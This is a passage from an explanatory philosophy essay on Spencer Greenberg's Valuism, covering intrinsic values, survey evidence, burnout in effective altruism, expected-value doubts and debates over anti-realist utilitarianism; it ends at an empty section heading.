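# Spencer Greenberg's Valuism and its challenge to utilitarian effective altruism

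## What is Valuism, and is it just utilitarianism under another name?

Valuism is the life philosophy of working out what you value for its own sake, then using effective methods to create more of it. Its originator, Spencer Greenberg, is a mathematician and entrepreneur who founded Clearer Thinking, a website of free tools for making better decisions, and hosts its podcast. He explained Valuism in five essays in 2023, written with Amber Dawn Ace mainly for readers who, like him, doubt that any moral claim is objectively true.

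Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. *Debate*, a 2025 online post defending realism, illustrates this with the fact that its author has arms, which is true regardless of anyone's opinion. Moral anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way, but they disagree about what moral claims are. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false. Non-cognitivists think that they are neither true nor false. Subjectivists and relativists think that they can be true, but only relative to the attitudes of a person or a society.

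Utilitarianism is a theory about which acts are right, and some moral realists and some anti-realists accept it. The philosopher Tyler John, a utilitarian and an anti-realist, described its classical form to Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's podcast debate *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian* (2025). In this form, the value of the world is the sum of all pleasure and suffering across space and time, and the right act is the one that makes that sum largest. Philosophers call this hedonic utilitarianism, because only happiness and suffering count. Preference utilitarians try instead to satisfy as many preferences as possible, counting everyone's equally. John illustrated the difference with a successful person who goes to a remote island to die, and whose life's work then collapses without them ever finding out. They don't suffer from the collapse, but one of their strongest preferences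 is left unsatisfied.

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of finding the best ways to help others and acting on them, and the community around it. According to Greenberg and Ace, many members of this community call themselves hedonic utilitarians, including some who reject objective moral truth. Greenberg considers himself a member.

### From Bentham to Valuism

Greenberg read Jeremy Bentham, a founder of classical utilitarianism, in high school and recalls feeling that he already believed what he was reading. In college he called himself a classical utilitarian. He has given two accounts of why he stopped, one about his own mind and one about the status of morality.

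Greenberg began with the psychological account. In *Intrinsic Values* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, he said he had been "mis-modeling" his own brain by assuming that everything he valued beyond himself and the people close to him came down to the happiness and non-suffering of conscious beings. On reflection, he found that he also valued other things, such as people believing what is true and not doing a great deal of harm in the course of helping. A moral realist could accept all of this. Greenberg told the audience that deciding something is the one true value does not make the brain value only that.

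The other account begins with his loss of belief in objective moral truth. *Valuism* (Greenberg and Ace 2023), the first of the five essays, describes how he began to wonder what it could mean that he "should" maximize utility if no moral claim is objectively true. He thinks a "should" makes sense only relative to a goal, as in "you should do this if you want to achieve that". Whether an anti-realist can still be a utilitarian is a separate dispute. Losing his belief in moral truth left Greenberg with the practical question of how to decide what to do at all. He concluded that what he fundamentally values implies an answer, even if there is no objective one.

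Greenberg does not claim much originality for Valuism. He and Ace write that many people are already Valuists without knowing it, and his friend Kat Woods suggested the name. Ace helped him organize and explain the ideas but is not a Valuist.

### How the method works

Valuism depends on a psychological sense of "value". People can picture a state of the world and feel that it is good, bad or neutral. Most people feel that a loved one's happiness is good and a loved one's injury is bad, and feel neutral about one more stone on a pile. These feelings can differ by small degrees, as when someone slightly prefers one flavour of ice cream to another. So what a person values is a fact about their brain, and they can get it wrong when they introspect.

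Valuing something differs from wanting it. Greenberg and Ace imagine a devout nun who feels strong sexual desire but attaches negative value to having sex. Conversely, someone who values pleasure highly may not want any at a friend's funeral. Wants also come and go within minutes (seeing the calorie count can end the desire for a cupcake), while values tend to last.

Valuing something also differs from accepting an argument that it is valuable. Suppose a friend argues that destroying plants is bad, and you can find no flaw in the argument. You now agree, but if you feel nothing when you picture plants being destroyed, you hold a belief about plants without valuing them. Greenberg and Ace write that something similar can happen to a person debating someone who has read more philosophy. Unable to find a reason to value anything except the happiness of all conscious beings, the person concludes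 that everything else must matter only as a means to that happiness. They acknowledge, though, that accepting an argument intellectually can turn into real valuing over time.

The next step is to sort values into instrumental and intrinsic ones. An instrumental value is something a person values only for what it brings, while an intrinsic value is something they would go on valuing even if it brought nothing else. Cash is the usual example of an instrumental value, because nobody would care to have it if it couldn't buy anything, confer status or even be burned for warmth. Another way to test a value is to keep asking "why?". In an imaginary dialogue from Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023), Jordan practises the violin to express emotions. He values expressing them for the catharsis and the deeper connection with himself, and values those for happiness and inner peace, which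 he values for their own sake.

In one of Greenberg's examples, Althea believes she values freedom intrinsically. To test this, she can imagine two societies whose members are equally happy, one much freer than the other, and ask whether the freer one still seems better to her. It does not, because she values freedom only as a means to other people's happiness, which she thinks it increases. Someone else might give the opposite answer, and Greenberg thinks some libertarians would. The test is not biased against utilitarianism, since it moves Althea closer to it.

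The test is easy to get wrong. In the 2018 talk, Greenberg described someone who considers a heap of gold coins and rules out buying a pirate ship with it, but still tacitly assumes that the gold could become a statue of himself. He also warned against mistaking a pleasant feeling for a value. For example, people like watching kittens play with yarn, but few would want to fill the universe with them.

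Most people end up with several intrinsic values, which compete for time and money. Valuists divide their effort according to how much they care about each value and how easily they can create more of it, and treat none as worthless. This step takes more judgment than any other part of the method. Asked in 2018 how to weigh two conflicting values, Greenberg said he had no nice answer beyond reflecting on how much of one he would give up for how much of the other. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, he described a case where writing the values down helped. A depressed friend could not see what was wrong with her relationship, so he had her list her intrinsic values and then her boyfriend's good qualities. The lists barely overlapped, but the boyfriend matched her parents' values almost perfectly.

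The last step is to choose effective means. Greenberg and Ace treat this as a matter of logic, because valuing more of something implies preferring the method that produces more of it. This holds for a single value, but when someone has several, the most effective way to produce one may damage another, so the balancing has to come first. In an example from the 2018 talk, someone who wants to understand the world might plan on a master's degree, a doctorate and a professorship, when studying in her free time would give her most of what she wants. Greenberg applies the same standard to his own method. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that so much deliberation might backfire in practice, Greenberg agreed that it could and said that people should drop any technique that doesn't work for them, however good it is in theory.

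### The Intrinsic Values Test

Clearer Thinking built an online test to help people tell their intrinsic values from their instrumental ones. Users first learn the distinction and take a short quiz on it. They then rate 92 candidate values on a scale from −1 ("not something I value") through 0 (valued only for what it causes) to 5 ("an incredibly important intrinsic value"). Greenberg's team sorts these values into 22 categories, including happiness, truth, nature, learning and longevity. Greenberg and Ace draw on answers from 2,106 people who finished the test. Most reported more than one intrinsic value, and almost everyone, they say, has some that extend beyond the self.

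Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) describes an earlier, smaller study in which Greenberg tested 60 candidate values. In his US sample, 74 percent of people called their own happiness an intrinsic value. The figures were 69 percent for the happiness of people they know, 60 percent for humans being kind to each other, and 57 percent for humans having the freedom to pursue what they choose. Greenberg dropped about 30 percent of the data because the participants seemed not to understand the concept, which left 215 people. The write-up includes a warning that self-ratings are "not a definitive measure" of what anyone intrinsically values.

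The larger sample consists of 2,106 people who chose to take Clearer Thinking's *The Intrinsic Values Test*, a "fun, comprehensive quiz" of about 20 minutes, and finished it. Their answers are decent evidence that many people, once they have learned the distinction, sincerely report valuing several different things for their own sake. Because these people selected themselves, their answers don't show what share of the public would say the same. Clearer Thinking's *Do progressives and conservatives hold opposing values?* (2019) is a better guide to that, though still an imperfect one, because it used recruited participants. It presents the ratings of 321 people in the United States on 92 values. Conservatism correlated with spiritual values (0.49), and progressivism with diversity (0.38) and freedom (0.34). Values do seem to differ between people in patterned ways, as one would expect on Greenberg's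 view.

A larger sample would not fix the other weaknesses. The number of items a person ticks overstates the number of things that person values, because some items overlap. The 2019 list has separate statements about people everywhere being happy, people everywhere not suffering much and animals everywhere not suffering much, and a strict hedonic utilitarian could give all three the top rating while holding a single value. People may also misjudge which of their values are intrinsic. Before she reflected, Althea would have marked freedom as intrinsic. John raised this worry in the 2025 debate, saying that as a college freshman and an evangelical Christian he would have reported that he intrinsically valued only God, and that an ethics course later changed his mind. Greenberg granted that people can make mistakes in the test, but replied that it is still better than the way most people try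 to identify their values. That is a fair defence of the test as a tool for self-examination, but the data are weaker as evidence that human values are irreducibly plural, because a utilitarian can always say that the respondents stopped asking "why?" too soon.

### Selfishness, duty and subjectivism

Greenberg and Ace argue that pursuing your own values need not be selfish, because those values can concern more than yourself. They sort values into those about the self, those about a person's friends, family and community, and universal ones, which extend to strangers, animals or abstract things such as fairness. Greenberg's own list begins with less suffering and more happiness for all conscious beings, and the spread of truth. It also includes his loved ones' happiness, his own happiness, his honesty and keeping his commitments. But their argument rests on the values people actually have,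 so it cannot rule out somebody with cruel values, a worry that commenters and moral realists have both raised.

He also doesn't say that anyone ought to be a Valuist. He told Wiblin that there is no "should" in Valuism, which follows from his general view of "should". He and Ace write that people who ignore their intrinsic values are not wrong, immoral or irrational for doing so; they only end up with less of what they themselves consider valuable.

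Greenberg and Ace consider individual subjectivism the closest view to Valuism in academic philosophy. They say the two views differ, but refer readers to a ChatGPT answer for the reasons. One reason is clear enough from the essay itself. Individual subjectivism is a theory of moral truth, on which "stealing is wrong" is true for a speaker if the speaker disapproves of stealing. Valuism is a proposal about how to live, and it requires no theory of moral truth or of what moral language means. Greenberg and Ace call it compatible with error theory and non-cognitivism, both of which contradict subjectivism, and they think even a religious believer could adopt it.

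### Is a Valuist a utilitarian with a longer list?

Greenberg announced the finished series in July 2023 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's discussion site, in *Valuism* (spencerg, 2023). The first commenter, dan.pandori, objected that Valuism seems identical to the view of a utilitarian whose utility function consists of whatever he intrinsically values. His own function had terms for happiness, suffering, beauty and curiosity, and he considered such terms a normal part of utilitarian discussion. He added that most utilitarians he had talked to were preference utilitarians, and that he had never met a purely hedonic one.

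Another commenter, Brad West, countered that dan.pandori was the one redefining utilitarianism. West argued that people commonly use the word for maximizing the happiness and well-being of conscious beings, and that someone who adds truth as a further ultimate goal is no longer a utilitarian. He added that he leaned towards the hedonic version himself, and so was at least one example. dan.pandori replied that he knew such people existed, and that anyone criticizing hedonic utilitarianism should distinguish it from preference utilitarianism.

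Greenberg gave two reasons why Valuism has little in common with preference utilitarianism. First, preferences are not intrinsic values, since you may prefer Cheetos to nachos without valuing the eating of Cheetos for its own sake. Second, preference utilitarians count the preferences of all beings impartially, whereas a Valuist starts from his own values. The first reason is weaker, because a preference utilitarian can decide to count only those preferences that survive informed reflection, and these are quite similar to Greenberg's values. The second is harder to answer. Suppose two parents each have a daughter in danger, and a rescuer can reach only one of the girls. If the girls and their prospects are alike, utilitarians of either kind must rank the two outcomes equally, even if they are the girls' parents. Two Valuist parents can rank them in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

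That leaves dan.pandori's actual wording, about a utility function made up of one's own values, and here much depends on the word "utility". A reader on the forum LessWrong stumbled over it in the third essay, where Greenberg and Ace define utility as the sum of happiness minus suffering for all conscious beings. The usual concept, the reader objected, places no restriction on what an agent values, and covers even a machine that cares only about paperclips. Greenberg replied that the word has at least three meanings:

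- In hedonic utilitarianism, utility is happiness minus suffering. It is a quantity of something in the world, and it is the same quantity whoever does the measuring.
- In decision theory, it is a number attached to each possible outcome to show how good that outcome is by the agent's own lights. A rational agent, on the standard account, picks the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
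- In economics, it is a function that represents what a person is already seeking. Greenberg's example in the 2025 debate was somebody who cares about nothing except accumulating popcorn.

One could write a Valuist's outlook as a weighted sum, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ and so on, where each v is the amount of some valued thing in a state of the world and each w is how much the person cares about it. A decision theorist would call this a utility function. Hedonic utilitarianism is the special case with a single term, everyone's happiness minus everyone's suffering. But the popcorn collector and an egoist have utility functions too. If having one made a person a utilitarian, the word would no longer name a moral view that anybody could reject.

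The formula may not fit. Greenberg writes of balancing values, and he said in 2025 that he sees no great reason to maximize expected value outside special cases such as small, repeated bets. Some of his values are also about his own conduct. Other things being equal, a utilitarian would break a promise if that led two strangers to keep theirs, but someone who values keeping his own commitments might well refuse.

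Still, dan.pandori was right that Valuism and utilitarianism are similar. Valuists and utilitarians both judge states of the world, accept trade-offs, and care whether their methods work. A Valuist whose only intrinsic value was the happiness of all conscious beings would have the same aim as a hedonic utilitarian. Greenberg thinks no such person exists. The disagreement with utilitarians is therefore largely about what people value and whether that should determine what they do.

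### Can intrinsic and instrumental values come apart?

A third commenter in the same thread, Roman Leventov, attacked the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental values, on which Valuism depends. He drew on AI engineering, where developers train a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. He argued that human values are reward labels people give themselves during conscious reflection, training their own planning to produce behaviour that is adaptive and that they also like. He saw nothing intrinsic about these labels, and argued that so-called intrinsic values are instrumental to one another. He also denied that values are a force separate from habit, culture and bodily pleasure, since they derive from all three. On this view, a person who tries to produce more of what the labels mark risks optimizing a measure at the expense of the good behaviour it was supposed to encourage.

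Greenberg replied briefly that Leventov was using the word to mean something else. One line of work defines values as self-assigned rewards, but someone who defines them differently has not necessarily misunderstood them. This is enough to answer the first half of the objection. Jordan's happiness may well make him a better violinist, but the test allows an intrinsic value to have useful effects, as long as he would still value it without them.

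The point about origins still holds. Greenberg and Ace contrast a life guided by intrinsic values with one driven by habit, urges and imitation of other people, but the contrast is less clear if imitation helped to form those values. Greenberg acknowledged to a questioner in 2018 that evolution and culture probably both influence what people intrinsically value. He added that thought experiments can change a person's values by exposing inconsistencies in them. If so, Althea's test may change the values that a person is using it to discover.

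## Do effective altruists value only utility, and how would a Valuist choose causes?

Greenberg criticizes effective altruists who call themselves hedonic utilitarians and say that utility is the only thing of value, or at least the only thing they should value. In the third Valuism essay, Greenberg and Ace argue that nobody actually values only utility, and that this view can psychologically harm people who believe it. They argue separately that the view is usually incoherent for people who reject objective moral truth.

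Effective altruism does not require anyone to think this way. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) calls its underlying view "beneficentrism", the idea that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among one's central life projects. Utilitarians think this is all there is to fundamental morality, but other people can combine it with other duties and loyalties. Jeff Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, describes utilitarianism as a moral theory meant to govern every decision, and effective altruism as a practical project people can take up as much or as little as they like. Still, Sebo cites a 2019 survey in which a high percentage of effective altruists endorsed utilitarianism or some other theory that judges acts by their consequences. In the 2025 Clearer Thinking debate, John told Greenberg that he had watched the community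 drift from utilitarianism towards pluralism over the past decade, which he found "kind of sad". If he is right, fewer effective altruists now hold the view Greenberg attacks.

### Does anyone value only utility?

Someone who says "only utility is valuable" may be reporting what their own brain assigns value to. Greenberg and Ace think any such report is very likely false, though they admit they can't prove it. Their general reason is that natural selection favours survival, and 50,000 years ago other kinds of brain would have rapidly outcompeted one that cared equally about everybody's happiness. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone is born a pure utilitarian, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone could become one, since Greenberg and Ace also believe that accepting an argument can gradually change what a person values.

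They therefore ask hedonic utilitarians to check their reactions to particular cases. Is it just as good for one person to have all the happiness as for everyone to share it? Is a world of microscopic, unintelligent robots having orgasms better than a slightly less happy world of complex beings pursuing their goals? Should your family's happiness matter no more to you than that of a stranger who will certainly be born in a million years? Hedonic utilitarianism implies a yes to each, but Greenberg doubts that anyone's reactions match those answers.

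In another case, you must decide whether to let someone you love suffer terribly in exchange for a 1 percent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. The gamble spares 0.01 × 101 = 1.01 people on average, while refusing it spares one. A hedonic utilitarian who goes by expected value must therefore accept the gamble, even though 99 times out of 100 the loved one suffers and nobody benefits.

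A person might refuse the gamble in this case out of love or out of dislike for long odds. If the loved one were replaced with another stranger, only the dislike of long odds would remain, and many people would probably still refuse. The role of love is easier to see if the choice is between sparing your own child for certain and sparing two strangers for certain. Parents who choose their child value that child's happiness above other people's, and there must be a great many of them.

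Even so, these reactions only show what people value in Greenberg's psychological sense. A utilitarian can accept them and reply that utilitarianism is a theory of what people should aim at, not of what they already value. On this view, a mother's greater love for her daughter than for a stranger's child doesn't refute utilitarianism, just as a smoker's cravings don't refute the advice to quit.

Greenberg and Ace largely concede the point for moral realists. They write that someone who believes in objective moral truth can consistently value many things and feel obliged to prioritize only one. When a commenter on the EA Forum complained that philosophers had good answers to the essay, Greenberg replied that his first two arguments were about human psychology, and that he was responding to what effective altruists had told him they believed. So the first argument works against people who say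 "I value only utility" as a factual claim about themselves. Anti-realists are more vulnerable to it than realists, because many of them say that their ethics expresses their own values.

John argued that happiness may be what people valued all along, and called this the coincidence argument. People are usually happy when they get what they want, so it is hard to tell whether we care about satisfying our preferences or about the happiness that comes with it. To separate the two, John imagined a species like the Vulcans that has preferences but no conscious feelings. He was unsure whether its preferences would matter at all, and took this as a sign that pleasure might be the only thing that matters. He suggested that we might likewise value rights for the happiness they bring, since respecting them stops people from killing each other.

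Greenberg agreed that many things people care about lead back to happiness when someone keeps asking why, but denied that all of them do. Both men rely on the kind of test that Althea applied to freedom. In one of Greenberg's examples, a man secretly watches somebody in the shower, and the victim never finds out. John replied that hedonists can condemn voyeurism as a bad norm, but he accepted the example as a good test of what is intrinsically valuable. Truth, freedom and friendship tend to make people happier, so a pluralist would expect the same overlap that John points to, and the overlap can't settle whether happiness is the only intrinsic value. The evidence has to come from cases where something people value doesn't add to happiness, and John described his own reactions to those cases as not very clear.

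Besides utility, effective altruists most likely value truth. Greenberg and Ace have seen members use "mental gymnastics" to justify truth-seeking by its effects on happiness, when the simpler explanation is that they care about truth for its own sake. Greenberg and Ace think this also helps explain why so many effective altruists dislike lying, and even persuasive marketing. But honesty is useful to a movement that depends on evidence and trust, so the utilitarian explanation is more plausible than they suggest. A better test would be whether effective altruists object to a lie that is certain to do more good than harm and that nobody will ever discover. Those who still object would be valuing truth for its own sake.

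### Does denying other values cause burnout?

Greenberg's second argument is that people who believe in only one value push away their other values or feel guilty about them, which can lead to severe burnout. He says he has seen this happen "quite a few times" and refers readers to Tyler Alterman's detailed account, *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022).

Alterman joined the movement after reading an article that put the cost of saving a child's life at about $800. He reckoned that he could raise that much in the couple of hours it took to watch a film, and concluded that watching one made him a murderer. He began working 12 to 14 hours a day and gave up making art, calling his mother and hoping to become a father. After a couple of years he began to tire, so he let films, poems and dancing back into his life, but only to restore his energy for work. While he did these things,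 part of him kept urging, "Refresh me faster!" He soon felt worse than he had without them. He lost the will to live, and spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses. It helped him to decide that no outside authority had imposed his obligation. He simply wanted to help people, and he also wanted love, art and dancing for their own sake.

A commenter pointed out that Alterman had also had a mysterious gut illness. Alterman answered that his burnout and depression began about nine months before the illness, and that his doctors said such symptoms often follow severe stress. His account is a single case, and his explanation differs somewhat from Greenberg's. Alterman blames his belief in an external, all-consuming obligation. A person could hold that belief while recognizing several values. The $800 article's author had warned him that nobody can do completely effective things all the time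 "without going crazy".

The broadest data come from *EA Survey 2022*, in which Willem Sleegers and David Moss of Rethink Priorities asked members how effective altruism had affected their mental health. Of those who answered, 36.8 percent reported an improvement, 36.0 percent little or no change, 13.6 percent a slight decline and 2.8 percent a great decline. The most engaged members were more likely to report both improvement and decline. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (2025), by the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, concludes from such surveys that the evidence "lightly points toward" a good or neutral effect for most people. The team warns that people who left after bad experiences are probably under-represented, and it knows of no comparison with similar people outside the movement. These figures count against the idea that effective altruism commonly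 makes people ill, but they hardly test Greenberg's claim, because the survey question was about involvement in the movement, not the belief that only utility matters.

Psychologists who study passion have come closer to the mechanism he describes. They distinguish harmonious passion, which a person pursues flexibly alongside the rest of life, from obsessive passion, which is rigid and feels compulsory. In *Passion for a cause*, St-Louis, Carbonneau and Vallerand (2016) studied three samples of 108, 83 and 77 volunteers for local and international causes. Obsessive passion was associated with more injuries, and self-neglect helped to explain the link. Over a three-month mission, obsessive volunteers' health tended to decline, while harmonious passion predicted better health and more satisfaction. *Perceived stress and harmonious passion* reviews research on teachers that shows a similar pattern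 for burnout. These findings support the view that a cause can harm people when it crowds out everything else. But the volunteers were not necessarily utilitarians, and a utilitarian's passion could be harmonious.

Utilitarians can answer the burnout argument by saying that exhausted people do less good, so they can look after themselves as a means to helping others. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs a mental health programme for effective altruists, promotes it partly on these grounds, reporting that participants gained the equivalent of about eight working hours a week. Alterman tried something similar, but it failed. One reason, Sebo suggests, is that people who see their family or career mainly as a means to doing good may not be able to "show up" in those roles in the right way.

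A more sophisticated utilitarian can take this into account. Sebo compares doing good to playing football, where it would be a mistake to choose each pass by estimating its effect on winning the World Cup. Players do better by concentrating on the game. In the same way, utilitarians may do most good by coming to love their friends and their work as ends, while still holding the theory that only total welfare matters. They would then have several intrinsic values in Greenberg's sense, so they could no longer claim to value only utility. But they could keep their theory and treat the burnout argument as advice about how to live with it. If a cherished activity did no good for anyone else and giving it up would do more good overall, a utilitarian would still have a reason to give it up that a Valuist might not accept.

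### How would a Valuist choose causes?

Valuism does not prescribe causes, and it leads to effective altruism only for people with certain values. Greenberg and Ace say that you may be a "Valuist EA" if your altruistic values are strong and you use reason and evidence to create a lot of what you value. They think the effective altruism community's main shared value is more happiness and less suffering for everyone, followed by truth-seeking. This view resembles Chappell's beneficentrism, but without any claim about what people should do.

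Greenberg and Ace predict that if more effective altruists became Valuists, almost all of them would still devote a large part of their time and energy to improving the world, and would also feel freer to invest in their own happiness and that of the people they love. Nobody has tested this prediction. Alterman still wanted to help after he lost his sense of obligation. But one reader of his essay, who recognized her own history in it, had stopped trying to have an impact and cut ties with the community before cautiously returning. People driven mainly by guilt might well give less without it.

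Much of the case for the movement's usual causes is utilitarian. As John explained, money goes further in poor countries, animals suffer too, and future suffering and happiness count as much as present ones, which makes preventing human extinction extremely important. Valuists can support all three causes, though perhaps for different reasons. A Valuist who cares about the growth of knowledge has a further reason to prevent extinction, while one who cares about existing people, but not about adding happy people to the future, has less reason to prevent it than a classical utilitarian. John also noted that utilitarianism arguably gives insects priority over humans because there are so many insects, but a Valuist who cares more about humans need not prioritize insects.

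Chappell gives the example of a charity that can educate 100 children in South Sudan or, for the same money, 1,000 in Bangladesh. He thinks it should choose Bangladesh, because otherwise 900 more children go without schooling. Valuists who care only about the children's welfare would agree. Valuists who also care about reaching the most disadvantaged might accept educating fewer children to do so, though they would first have to ask whether they value reaching them for its own sake. Chappell thinks people drawn to the South Sudanese option may be confusing fairness to groups with fairness to individuals, and on reflection some of them might agree with him.

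Effective altruists already spread their support widely. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, at least half of respondents to a 2024 survey thought that each listed cause should receive significant resources or more. But this doesn't show that they have several values, because utilitarians who disagree about the facts would also support different causes.

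### Should a Valuist maximize expected value?

Much of the case for reducing extinction risk depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous benefit. Greenberg doubts that this is always a good way to decide. In the 2025 debate he described a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. One round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximizes expected value should accept the bet every time it is offered.

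After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times the starting value, but the chance that the world still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 percent. The expected value rises only because the world would be 1,024 times as valuable in the one case in roughly 840 where it survives. Playing another round always has a higher expected value than stopping, yet a person who never stops is certain to destroy everything eventually.

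Greenberg makes an exception for small, repeated bets, because their gains and losses even out over time. He pointed out that for large stakes, serious gamblers use something like the Kelly criterion, which sets the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Under that rule, they would stake 2 percent of their money on an even-money bet with a 51 percent chance of winning, but the bet on the world requires them to stake everything.

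John agreed that the objections to expected value are serious, but said that the alternatives look "pretty grim" too. If we ignore very small probabilities, for instance, a prize might matter a great deal at a 1 percent chance and not at all at 0.99 percent. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed giving bad outcomes extra weight, but John thinks this still allows tiny chances of huge benefits to dominate the decision. Greenberg admitted that he has no complete replacement for expected value.

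His doubts aren't specific to Valuism, since a utilitarian could be cautious about risk and a Valuist could be willing to take risks. They also don't clearly count against work on preventing extinction. People who dread losing everything have an extra reason to reduce the risk of extinction, but those who dislike the thought that their donation will probably achieve nothing have a reason to buy malaria nets instead.

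### Does welfare win anyway?

A commenter on the third essay, whom Greenberg addressed as Tyler, argued that utilitarian considerations should dominate even for pluralists with ordinary values, because people care a great deal about welfare compared with other things and effective altruism has found ways to do a lot about it. If this objection is right, the dispute may not affect which causes people should choose.

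Whether this follows depends on how the value of an additional unit of something changes as there is more of it. Suppose a donor has $900 to divide between welfare and truth, and gives each unit of welfare a weight of 5 and each unit of truth a weight of 4. A dollar buys 100 units of welfare or one unit of truth. If the weights are fixed, a dollar adds 500 units of value when spent on welfare and 4 when spent on truth, so the donor should spend all $900 on welfare.

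Now suppose each additional unit matters less than the one before, so total value is 5 ln W + 4 ln T, where W and T are the amounts of welfare and truth the donor buys. If x dollars go to welfare, one more dollar adds about 5/x there and about 4/(900 − x) if spent on truth. These are equal when x is 500, so the donor gives $500 to welfare and $400 to truth. The low price of welfare doesn't affect this split, because multiplying W by 100 only adds a constant to its logarithm.

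The second calculation assumes that the donor's $900 buys all the welfare and truth there is. Real donors add a tiny amount to a world that already contains a great deal of both, so their gift barely changes how much the next unit matters. Fixed weights are therefore the better assumption for a small donor facing a global problem, and the commenter is right that such a donor should usually give everything to one cause. That cause need not be welfare, because the donor must first decide how much truth is worth a given amount of welfare, which can't be worked out from ratings of 5 and 4 on the Intrinsic Values Test. But if relieving suffering is as cheap as effective altruists believe, the donor would have to give truth a very large weight to choose it over welfare. This reasoning follows Greenberg and Ace's own advice that Valuists take into account how easy each value is to create.

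The argument is weaker for the rest of a person's life. In a version quoted by a commenter on Alterman's essay, ThomasW argued that some careers may do hundreds of times more good than others, but no life contains hundreds of times more friendship, so people must either give friendship an extremely high weight or let impact decide everything. Friendship does have diminishing returns, since losing your only friend is much worse than losing your tenth. But if you valued strangers' happiness as highly as your friends' and could help thousands of strangers, you might still keep only as much friendship as you needed to go on working. Greenberg's prediction that Valuists would give a large part of their effort, but not nearly all of it, therefore depends on their caring more about the people close to them.

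## Can someone who denies objective morality still be a utilitarian?

Greenberg's third argument concerns effective altruists who call themselves utilitarians but reject objective moral truth. Greenberg and Ace think that this combination is incoherent in most cases. Their essay gives the argument in a few sentences, and Greenberg's general view of "should" supplies the rest:

1. A "should" makes sense only relative to a goal.
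2. If there is no objective moral truth, a person's ultimate goals can come only from what that person intrinsically values.
3. People intrinsically value several things, of which utility is at most one.
4. So an anti-realist who says "I should maximize utility and nothing else" has nothing to base that "should" on.

The argument depends most on step 2, because a person might get a goal from somewhere else, such as a principle they have decided to live by. A judge may pity a defendant and still sentence him by the law alone, without thinking the law reflects any objective moral truth. Greenberg could reply that the judge must value the rule of law. But Greenberg also distinguishes valuing something from accepting an argument for it, so he can't assume that everyone who acts on a principle values it in his sense.

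"Incoherent" also seems too strong. Step 3 is a claim about psychology, so anti-realists who wrongly deny it are mistaken about themselves without contradicting themselves. Anyone who valued only utility could say "I should maximize utility" in Greenberg's sense. At most, the argument shows that anti-realist utilitarians usually have no good basis for leaving out their other values.

### How common is this combination?

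In a Twitter poll Greenberg ran, more than half of the effective altruists who answered said they were not moral realists. The respondents were self-selected, and some of those who said they were not realists may have been undecided. The poll also doesn't show how many of the anti-realists were utilitarians. If 60 percent of a group reject realism and 60 percent are utilitarians, the share who do both could be anything from 20 to 60 percent. *Debate*, the post defending realism, says its view differs from that of "a lot of effective altruists", which fits the poll but is one person's impression.

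Greenberg relies more on his conversations with effective altruists, few of whom could explain clearly how they combined utilitarianism with anti-realism. Their explanations usually differed, and many, he says, deny objective moral truth but still talk as though it existed. This is a fair reason to think that they haven't worked out their position, but a weaker reason to think the position is wrong. Mathematicians, for example, all agree that 7 is prime even though they have never agreed on what numbers are.

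### How do philosophers answer the argument?

Greenberg had published a longer essay on this argument in August 2022, in which he answered objections from effective altruists and philosophers. A commenter he addressed as Tyler challenged the shorter 2023 version in detail. This was probably Tyler John, since the commenter mentioned having discussed the subject with Greenberg before, and John recalled such a conversation at the start of their 2025 debate. The commenter agreed that some anti-realist utilitarians are mistaken for roughly Greenberg's reasons, but he thought philosophers had several good answers to the charge of incoherence.

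One option is moral fictionalism, the view that it can make sense to talk in terms of moral truths even if there aren't any, much as people say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. On this view, it can make sense to say "you should maximize utility." But fictionalism doesn't explain why someone should adopt the utilitarian fiction over another, and people would presumably choose between fictions based on what they value.

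Constructivists think there are moral truths but that people's own attitudes create them. On some versions, a person should do whatever follows from their own values after careful reasoning. This makes sense of "should" without realism, but it is close to Greenberg's step 2 and leads to utilitarianism only for people whose values support it.

The commenter also distinguished values people endorse from values they merely have, which threatens step 2 more directly. A man may feel pleased whenever his rival fails, for no further reason, yet wish he didn't and refuse to act on the feeling. If it makes sense to act only on the values one endorses, an anti-realist who has many values but endorses only one could sensibly act on that one alone.

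Someone who denies objective morality might still arrive at utilitarianism through reflective equilibrium, which means comparing general principles with judgements about particular cases and revising whichever seems less certain until the two fit together. The resulting theory can differ from the person's spontaneous feelings, but it won't necessarily be utilitarian.

Greenberg replied that he had not heard most of these defences from the effective altruists whose beliefs he was describing. The commenter said he had thought the post was about which views are true or desirable, and Greenberg promised to make his meaning clearer. The commenter had by then skimmed the 2022 essay, which he thought looked "pretty good" and covered many of his points.

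Greenberg's reply protects his claim about effective altruists, but it weakens the argument. Whether two views are compatible doesn't depend on how well the people who hold them can defend them. If the distinction between having and endorsing a value makes anti-realist utilitarianism coherent, then it is coherent even for effective altruists who have never heard of the distinction.

In another EA Forum discussion, an anti-realist called Devin objected that Greenberg passes over realism too quickly, as if it were easy to understand. Devin thinks realists have just as much trouble explaining moral disagreement. Some in effect define "value" by their own theory, although other people use the word for something else. Others blame disagreement on irrationality, which commits them to a doubtful prediction about what rational people would agree on.

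Devin also cited the writer Brian Tomasik, who said that if the true morality turned out to be torturing as many squirrels as possible, he would conclude that he didn't care about morality. Many people would probably react the same way. If so, a moral "should" can motivate people only when it connects to something they care about, even if moral realism is true.

### What does John mean by calling utilitarianism true?

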